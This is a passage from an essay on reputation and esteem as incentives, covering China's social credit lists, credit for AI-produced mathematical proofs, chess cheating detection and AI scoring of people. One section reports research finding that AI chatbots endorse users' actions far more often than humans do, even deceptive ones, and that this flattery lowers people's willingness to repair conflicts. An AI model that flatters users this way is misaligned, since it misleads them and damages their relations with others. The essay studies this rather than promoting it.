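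Debtors can also evade the restrictions. Cao describes a debtor called Gu who took 25 trips abroad while under them and moved money through his parents-in-law's bank cards. A court eventually convicted him. Gu could evade the restrictions because he had relatives willing to help and money to hide, so they are probably harder on people who have neither.

### Does the list make people pay?

Courts added 2.457 million names to the list in 2024, down 23.4% from 2023 in the first fall since the list began. They restored the credit of 2.821 million, up 35.4%, according to court data that the trading platform Webull reposted. *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* (Zhu, 2026) gives a further fall of 5.2% for 2025. Zhu applies this figure to the whole list, whereas Cao also describes it as a fall in new names.

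A senior court official told reporters that the trend shows enforcement and social credit are working. But since 2024 the Supreme People's Court has told judges to separate debtors who won't pay from those who can't, as the news digest GMT8 Press explains. Listing fewer people who can't pay would shorten the list even if nobody became more honest. It would also mean that courts had been punishing many people who couldn't pay.

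The money recovered gives a more direct test. In the first half of 2025, courts completed 41.96% of enforcement cases and had an enforcement rate of 54.38% (roughly the share of the money due that they collected), according to GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025). A year later the rates were 40.86% and 51.14%, 魏 (2026) reported for the People's Daily in *最高法公布上半年司法审判工作情况 全国先行调解成功案件数同比增超八成*. The number of new cases rose by nearly a tenth over the same period. These small declines might reflect a harder year for debtors or lighter use of the list, and the figures can't separate the two.

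The tax authority's blacklist suggests that publicity has a limited effect on large debts. In the first nine months of 2026, the authority removed 12,028 names. 张 (2026), in *今年以来1219户重大税收违法失信主体实现信用修复* (China Youth Daily), reports that 1,219 of these had paid everything they owed and applied to leave early. They had paid 1.355 billion yuan in all, or about 1.1 million each on average. The other 90% came off automatically when their time ran out. Some of these may have been empty companies that could never have paid. But the pattern resembles Perez-Truglia and Troiano's American experiment, where telling the neighbours made a difference only to people with small tax debts.

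Nobody seems to have randomly chosen which debtors to list, so the causal evidence comes from comparing places. The central government named 43 cities and districts as social credit demonstration areas in 2015 and 2016. The economist Kong Dongmin and two colleagues (2022) found that companies in these areas improved more on measures of social responsibility than companies elsewhere. However, well-run cities were more likely to qualify, and companies may have become better at reporting good deeds. The comparison doesn't cover what individuals did for their neighbours.

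### Points for good conduct in Rongcheng

Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, ran the best-known local scheme. The journalist Simina Mistreanu described it in *Foreign Policy* in 2018. Each adult started with 1,000 points, and officials added or subtracted points according to a published list.

| What a resident did | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Got a traffic ticket | Lost 5 points |
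| Won a departmental award | Gained 5 points |
| Won a city award, for example for an act of heroism | Gained 30 points |
| Volunteered or gave to charity through the city's programmes | Gained points |
| Drove while drunk | Fell straight to a C grade |

A person's grade, from A+++ to D, depended on their point total. Someone who won a city award and got two traffic tickets would have 1,020 points. People with top grades could rent public bicycles without a deposit, got about $50 off their winter heating and could borrow on better terms.

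City departments supplied most of the records, and an official told Mistreanu that every change needed supporting documents. Some villages and neighbourhoods also had their own record keepers and added rules about local conduct, such as how people treated their relatives. A villager could therefore earn credit for helping an elderly neighbour, which is similar to the unseen work that tends to earn no esteem. But someone had to see the help, or the villager had to report it. Some neighbourhoods also displayed photographs of exemplary residents.

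Dazhai-style production teams had also based material rewards on neighbours' judgements, but a bad rating there reduced a family's basic income, while Rongcheng's rewards were mostly small conveniences. Even so, a D grade in Rongcheng was an official mark against someone's character, and residents at first could not opt out of being scored.

After the central government limited penalties, Rongcheng rewrote its rules. By 2021, according to Brussee, its scheme had become voluntary and relied on encouragement. Other cities did the same or let their schemes lapse. Participation in voluntary schemes was usually low. Early counts found 60,000 users in Wuhu (1.5% of the population), 210,059 in Xiamen (5%) and 1.87 million in Hangzhou (15%). Fewer people used the schemes regularly, and many residents didn't know that their city had one.

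Xiamen later attracted users by letting patients with a good enough score see a doctor at 67 public hospitals without paying a deposit first. The Fujian Daily reports that 999,000 people had used this service by the end of July 2026, saving more than 14 million minutes in total, or about 14 minutes each. People seem to have joined to avoid queuing at the cashier's desk, and there is no sign that they care whether anyone admires their score.

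### What people in China think of it

The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018 and published the results in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (2019). Of those surveyed, 80% approved of social credit systems, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Approval was highest among older, richer, better educated and urban people. Many saw the systems as a way to get benefits and to make others behave honestly in a country with a history of scandals over unsafe food and fraud.

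It is less clear what these people approved of. More than 80% had used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, but only 7% said they belonged to one run by a local government. Some may have liked benefits such as renting a bicycle without a deposit, but had no opinion about courts banning people from trains.

Support also depends on what people have learned about the system. Xu Xu, Kostka and Cao Xun (2022) ran an experiment with 750 college students in three regions of China. Students who learned that the authorities could use social credit for repression supported it significantly less. Telling students that it helped to keep social order didn't raise support. In a separate national survey of 2,028 internet users, people who had learned about social credit from state media supported it more. High approval may therefore partly reflect news censorship.

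People may also hide what they think. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) used list experiments to measure support for the Communist Party. In a list experiment, researchers show one group a few harmless statements and a second group the same statements plus a sensitive one, then ask everyone only how many they agree with. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.6, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed their own answer. When asked directly, over 90% of Chinese citizens routinely say they support the government. The list experiments put support for the Party between 50% and 70%.

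Complaining about a credit scheme is less dangerous than opposing the Party, so subtracting the same amount from Kostka's 80% would be wrong. The survey is still good evidence that many middle-class city dwellers liked the idea. It can't show that people on a court's list accept their penalties, because they are a small minority of any national sample.

### When an opinion becomes an official record

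If Wen's neighbours think he cheated his creditor, a friend who knows the whole story can still sell him a ticket or give him a job. Once a court blacklists him, the booking system blocks him from buying a ticket regardless of what anyone thinks, so he is no longer protected by people's disagreement about him.

A bad record can also lead to restrictions in parts of life unrelated to the offence. Chinese officials and economists often describe their approach as "break trust in one place, face restrictions everywhere". One economist repeats the phrase in 倪 (2026), *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成*, an article about a blacklist that the national financial regulator introduced in October 2026. Another expects the list to restrict finance workers' careers for life. The regulator must warn people before listing them and let them object. People on the list can apply to leave it after a year if they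 meet the regulator's conditions.

However, leaving a list doesn't always clear a person's name. According to *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a commentary in the Economic Daily (经济日报), credit repair changes a record from "dishonest, not repaired" to "dishonest, repaired" but never deletes it. This gives people a reason to make amends, as Braithwaite's theory of shame recommends, but others may still find the old label.

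Legal penalties can also weaken the esteem that good conduct earns, as compulsion probably did in Cuba. If a community banned people from travelling because they had missed care shifts, it might fill the shifts, but carers might no longer be admired for doing them.

In some ways an official record is fairer than gossip. Wen receives notice, written reasons and a right of appeal, which a villager who loses his good name to gossip usually does not. But if 1% of the listings in 2024 were mistakes, courts wrongly listed about 24,600 people that year. The safeguards also depend on judges being willing to rule against other officials, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

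| Question | The courts' list | Rongcheng's original scheme | Voluntary schemes with rewards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake? | Travel, spending, some jobs, a child's private school and standing | Discounts, loan terms and standing | Small conveniences |
| Can people leave? | Only by paying, settling, waiting or winning an appeal | Only by moving away | Yes |
| Can they go unobserved? | Hardly, since courts trace assets with over ten agencies | Partly, but less so in villages with record keepers | Yes, by not joining |
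| Can they contest the verdict? | Yes, in the same court and then the one above | Partly, by asking officials to check the documents | It varies, but they lose little |
| Are there other sources of esteem? | Yes, but the public label may follow them | Yes, though fewer where neighbourhoods displayed good residents | Yes |

The courts' list is coercive, and its defenders don't deny it. They argue that a creditor who has won in court deserves to be paid and that other countries also force people to pay, for example by seizing their wages. That is a reasonable defence of making Wen pay, but not of making him do unpaid work he never agreed to do.

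Automation could make official records much more intrusive. Brussee found that, as of 2023, people rather than AI decided on penalties, and many records were poorly digitised. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports a Chinese legal scholar's concern that adding AI would help the government monitor and assess citizens but risk creating large-scale surveillance. Agencies would be most tempted to use surveillance for tasks that are hard to observe. To score how patiently someone cares for a parent at night, an agency would need a camera or microphone in the bedroom.

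### Would rewards alone avoid the problem?

The system has been weaker at honouring good conduct than at punishing bad conduct. In *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards* (2019), Severin Engelmann and colleagues examined 194,829 records on Beijing's official social credit website and 942 reports on the national one. Most blacklist entries explained in detail what someone had done and what penalty followed. Entries on the "redlists" of praiseworthy people and companies were much vaguer about what had earned the praise, so a reader could not learn from them how to earn it.

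The 2026 list of rewards includes public commendation, quicker paperwork, fewer inspections, easier boarding at airports and membership perks on internet platforms. Apart from the commendation, most of these would appeal just as much to someone who didn't care what others thought. The rewards can be valuable to companies. Regulators in Fujian normally don't inspect the 598,000 companies with an A grade without a reason.

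Withholding a reward can harm people, depending on what the reward is. When a Xiamen patient with a high score skips the deposit, nobody else has to pay more, and the queue at the cashier's desk may get shorter. If a high score instead moved patients to the front of the queue for a doctor, everyone without one would wait longer, because priority is a positional good. Under Nozick's test, a patient who lost their place this way could fairly call the policy a threat.

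Reward-only schemes have mostly avoided coercion because their rewards are small, but small rewards also limit what the schemes can achieve. Ninety minutes of free cycling won't persuade many people to sit up all night with a sick stranger. A city might find enough carers if it offered more, such as first choice of public housing, but people who needed a flat would then find it harder to refuse work they didn't want to do.

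## Earning credit and esteem when AI does the work

A city can thank a carer for sitting up all night with a sick stranger because everyone can tell who did it. It is harder to know whom to thank when an AI system did most of the work. Esteem requires an achievement that people can attribute to someone, an audience that cares about it, and a person who wants that audience's approval. In 2026, mathematicians saw the effects of attribution breaking down.

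### What a proof used to show

Mathematicians give their results away and, according to *A critique of the mathematical economy* (Gutiérrez, 2026), get good referee reports, prizes and letters of recommendation in return. Gutiérrez values a result by how long a typical mathematician would need to produce it. By that measure, a proof loses most of its value once a machine can find it quickly.

A hard proof was also evidence of the ability of the person who found it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) writes that the best jobs went to whoever proved the hardest theorems, while good definitions and clear explanations earned no credit. This worked fairly well because people who solved famous problems had usually had an important new idea. But even then it had drawbacks. Bessis once announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He later realised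 that claiming the theorem had removed anyone else's reason to write it up.

In April 2026, Bessis imagined an AI company proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, within a year. *Beyond the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) returned to this prediction in November, after it had come true. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted four pages reporting that he had proved the hypothesis working with Claude, the company's AI model. The computer-checked proof ran to 17 million lines. Readers can't easily tell how much of the credit belongs to Alpöge and how much to the people who built Claude.

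Companies now compete to be first, too. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that on 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1970s conjecture about which algebraic calculations are hard, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day.

### New rules for a flood of papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science. Its 99-member programme committee changed the rules for 2027 because AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding them, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*.

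| Rule | The committee's reason |
|---|---|
| Nobody may submit more than five papers | Reviewers can't properly discuss an unlimited number |
| Authors must give their names | They should be willing to stand behind their work |
| The organisers publish every submission | This discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaking confidentiality |
| An author must explain each paper in a video | Authors should understand their results well enough to present them |
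| Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose it | AI can help with research and checking, but people should make the judgements |

Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, videos should last 20 to 30 minutes and show an author speaking. Reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. STOC also requires every listed author to be human.

The two previous conferences had each received about 800 submissions, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC lists 1,665. The limit of five papers per person may have kept out many more, but it doesn't stop a large number of people from each sending one or two. If each video lasts 25 minutes, watching every video once would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each committee member. As with AI-written code contributions, AI has reduced the effort of producing the work more than the effort of judging it.

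### Giving credit for understanding

Universities have the same problem when they hire. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) recommends a statement by a group of theory faculty, which asks hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards. Committees should also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

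A candidate who used AI to write 30 papers would then gain nothing from 27 of them. But the limit doesn't apply to work from before July 2026, so an established researcher can still submit a long record, while someone who started that month can show only three papers.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that the mathematics profession stop putting the highest value on the first proof of a result, especially when AI can find it with little human effort. The 32 mathematicians at the October summit would give more credit for explaining results, asking new questions, maintaining shared libraries of proofs and turning AI proofs into readable mathematics.

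Some people see this as moving the goalposts. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) replies that mathematicians have always decided which theorems matter, and that moving the goalposts is part of their job. Similarly, appraisers would be right to lower the price of gold the same day somebody learned to make it.

One mathematician's experience suggests that people can earn esteem by understanding a result they didn't produce. In October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her, and that almost no human had yet understood any of the new proofs. Moshkovitz then studied the proof with colleagues and an AI model.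 Aaronson reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that within about a month she had given two well-received talks on it and probably understood it as well as anyone. But she was already well known in the field, and few of the other 371 results will attract as large an audience.

Understanding is also harder to observe than a proof. Sussman (2026) points out in *Only Anatevka* that mathematicians can't reward understanding directly, so they reward things they can measure, chiefly published papers. A video is another imperfect measure, since an author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote. Answers to live questions are harder to fake, but live questioning takes up experts' time and favours confident speakers. Fortnow expects authors to word their AI disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees judge people by them. Recommendation letters have also become less informative, because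 many now seem to be AI-generated.

AI can also write explanations. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. If this becomes routine, a clear explanation will be no better evidence of its author's ability than a proof.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a stricter rule: subtract from a paper's credit everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. If a paper has ten equally important parts and AI could do six, the author gets credit for four. If next year's tools can do nine, the same work earns credit for one. The rule gives people little reason to learn anything a machine can already do. Yet Braverman argues that society needs many mathematically trained people who can keep control of machines instead of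 deferring to them, and they can acquire the judgement to do so only by doing mathematics.

The community has not settled on an answer. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) are asking researchers in *FOCS community survey* whether FOCS should still prioritize selecting the best papers. Reingold (2026) warns in *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* that small changes to publication rules won't let mathematicians go on working much as before.

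### Why people still watch human chess players

In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, compares mathematicians' use of AI to doping. The comparison works if mathematics is a sport, where people care who performed well and outside help spoils the performance.

Chess has stayed popular even though computers have played it better than people for decades. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and an ordinary phone can now beat any human. Yet Chess.com, the largest chess website, reached 100 million registered members in December 2022, and the following month more than 10 million people used it in a single day. Registrations overstate the number of regular players, and the pandemic, online streaming and a popular television series all contributed to the growth. Still, most people would rather watch humans play each other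 than watch computers do so, which suggests that they admire more than the quality of the moves.

Chess players can earn esteem for their play only if people know that they chose their own moves. Organisers of top tournaments scan players for hidden devices and often delay broadcasts so that nobody can send players a computer's advice. Chess websites employ staff to look for suspicious play.

Suspicion of cheating can do lasting damage. In 2022, world chess champion Magnus Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, then 19. Chess.com concluded that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games but found no conclusive evidence that he had cheated in person. Niemann admitted that he had cheated online when he was younger, denied the rest and sued for $100 million. The parties settled in 2023.

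Even an accurate test can flag many innocent people when cheating is rare. Suppose 140 of 100,000 players cheat. A test that flags all of them and one in every thousand honest players will flag about 240 people, about 100 of whom are innocent.

Chess loses nothing by banning computers during games, because nobody needs the moves for anything else, but banning AI from useful work can deprive people of results they need. In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician András Juhász asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but refused because they valued doing experiments themselves. Juhász thinks people may still value a human proof as they value handcrafted goods, but he doesn't think this justifies keeping AI away from important problems. Likewise, a town that banned AI from checking its water so that residents could show off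 their skill would have less safe water.

### What people will pay for human work

In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects demand for human work to remain substantial. As machines make ordinary goods cheaper, people have more money left over, and richer people spend more of it on restaurants, education and live entertainment. Imas cites research attributing over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes, and less than a quarter to changes in relative prices. He expects many future jobs to be in a "relational sector" where people value a product or service partly because a human provides it.

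Imas attributes part of this demand to people wanting what others want but can't have. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some randomly chosen others could not get it. Participants were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone.

Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for art prints, varying how much they said AI had contributed. Making a print the only copy instead of one of many added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to that of AI-generated art. Imas's explanation is that people think they could always get more of anything AI had helped to make.

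These results are about what buyers will pay to have something others lack, not how much they esteem the person who made it. Imas extends the argument to nurses, teachers and therapists, but the experiments he describes don't test whether people value care in the same way. Exclusivity also can't raise the value of checking a shared water supply, because everyone gets the safer water.

The economist Philip Trammell replied to the essay that richer people have probably spent proportionally more on human performers since the Dark Ages. Societies have since become hundreds of times richer, yet they still spend almost nothing on performers, mostly because people keep inventing other things to buy. Imas claims only that labour's share of income will remain substantial, not that it will rise.

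People can admire a singer without paying, but they have limited time to listen. If each of 1,000 people wanted an audience of 100 for one hour a week, everyone would have to spend 100 hours a week listening, compared with ten hours if each wanted an audience of ten. A society could therefore give many people a small circle of admirers, but it couldn't make them all famous.

### Can admiration for skill get dull work done?

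Watching someone check a monitoring screen is even less interesting than watching an average chess player. Mathematicians have a similar problem with the unglamorous work that AI leaves to them. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a website, announced by the mathematician Terence Tao, where volunteers correct the citations and unclear arguments in OpenAI's proofs. This helps anyone who wants to use the results, but there is no agreement yet on how to credit it. Sussman lists refereeing, teaching and simplifying other people's arguments among the activities that mathematicians have long treated as second-class.

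Organisers could make it easier to tell whether an inspector is paying attention. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and record whether the screeners notice them. A town could plant harmless faults in a copy of its water system's records and publicly thank inspectors who find them.

This would help people take pride in being good inspectors, but it wouldn't make anyone want to watch them. It would also work badly for tasks that most people can do well. A test of how skilfully someone keeps a sick person company would measure the wrong thing, since the patient mainly needs someone to come. Esteem for such work has to come from gratitude for turning up. AI threatens this gratitude less than it threatens admiration for rare ability, provided people still prefer human company.

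### When a chatbot always approves

People also have to care what their neighbours think. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether flattery from AI changes how people treat each other. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

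The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read advice from either a flattering AI or one more willing to disagree. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with one of these two kinds of AI.

In both experiments, people who got flattering advice were more certain they were right and less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising. They also trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to want to use it again. An exploratory analysis suggested that people were less willing to repair the conflict partly because the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view (p < 0.001 for both).

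The experiments measured what people said they would do soon after getting advice, so they don't establish that flattery damages friendships over months or years. They also didn't test whether people became less willing to contribute to shared tasks, though flattery could have that effect. For example, someone who skips a shift caring for a sick neighbour could ask a chatbot whether the other helpers are right to be annoyed. If it tells him that they are being unreasonable, their disapproval may bother him less and he may not make up for the missed shift.

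In Bénabou and Tirole's model, this would reduce the reputational weight μ. If approval from chatbots lowered μ from 1.0 to 0.8 in the earlier example without pay, the share of people contributing would drop from 70% to 60%. If μ fell to 0.6, the share would drop to 50%.

Chatbots may never have that much influence. Praise that everyone receives can't raise anyone's rank. Most people would probably still prefer one sincere compliment from a colleague to a hundred from a machine that compliments everybody. Developers can also reduce flattery, as the experiments' less flattering AI showed, though they have a reason to keep it if users prefer it.

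Approval from AI could also help a man whose only social circle despises him resist pressure to do something he thinks wrong. But the same support would help him ignore fair criticism. An AI that explained the group's view and told him when the group was treating him badly would be more useful than one that always took his side.

### Watching and scoring everyone

Judging people used to take too much time to do for everyone. Policy Horizons Canada's *AI in Assessments and Evaluations* (2025) describes how AI-generated applications are flooding institutions, which then use AI to assess them. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) report in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that employers now widely use AI to assess recorded interviews conducted without an interviewer. Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution* cites a World Economic Forum figure that more than 90% of companies use some kind of algorithm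 to screen candidates.

Human judges aren't very reliable either. The psychologist Inzlicht (2026) had to rank 30 students for an award and sort 200 job applications, and had little confidence in the results. Inzlicht suspected that a candidate's place in the pile, or the assessor's mood, affected the ratings, and began to wonder whether it was irresponsible not to use AI.

If AI could also observe everyday work cheaply, it would make reputation a stronger incentive. The careless orange picker in the kibbutz example had only a 20% chance of being noticed, and taking care became worthwhile for him once that chance exceeded 40%. A camera could raise it to 90%, but it would also record him resting because he felt ill, or crying after bad news from home.

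Scores can keep people working even when many of the scores are wrong. If AI produced a report on everyone in the earlier sickbed example, helping would remain worthwhile as long as fewer than 20% of the reports were false. At a 15% error rate, the AI could misjudge 3,000 people in a town of 20,000, and the town could still fill its care shifts. Officials who checked only whether the shifts were full would have no reason to notice the errors.

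Verdicts may also be hard to check. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* discusses tests of Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. In one, it wrongly flagged none of 306 research abstracts written before modern chatbots existed, but a true error rate of up to about 1% could still produce that result. If people had written all 1,665 STOC papers themselves, a 1% error rate would wrongly flag about 17. Pangram also flagged 14.9% of recent abstracts, but the researchers had no way to know how many of those flags were correct, and an author who wrote every word herself may have no better way to prove that she did.

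If many organisations use the same AI, a second opinion may not help. Suppose ten panels each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly rejecting a good carer. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If they all rely on one AI model that makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in ten.

AI could make some appeals easier, because a recording can prove that someone turned up, and an AI system could find the relevant moment in seconds. But people would have to accept constant recording to get that protection. A town could instead record only some shifts, chosen at random. In the orange-picking example, if every recorded lapse were detected, a camera would need to cover just over 40% of shifts to make careful work worthwhile. However, workers who didn't know which shifts were being recorded would have to act as though any shift might be.
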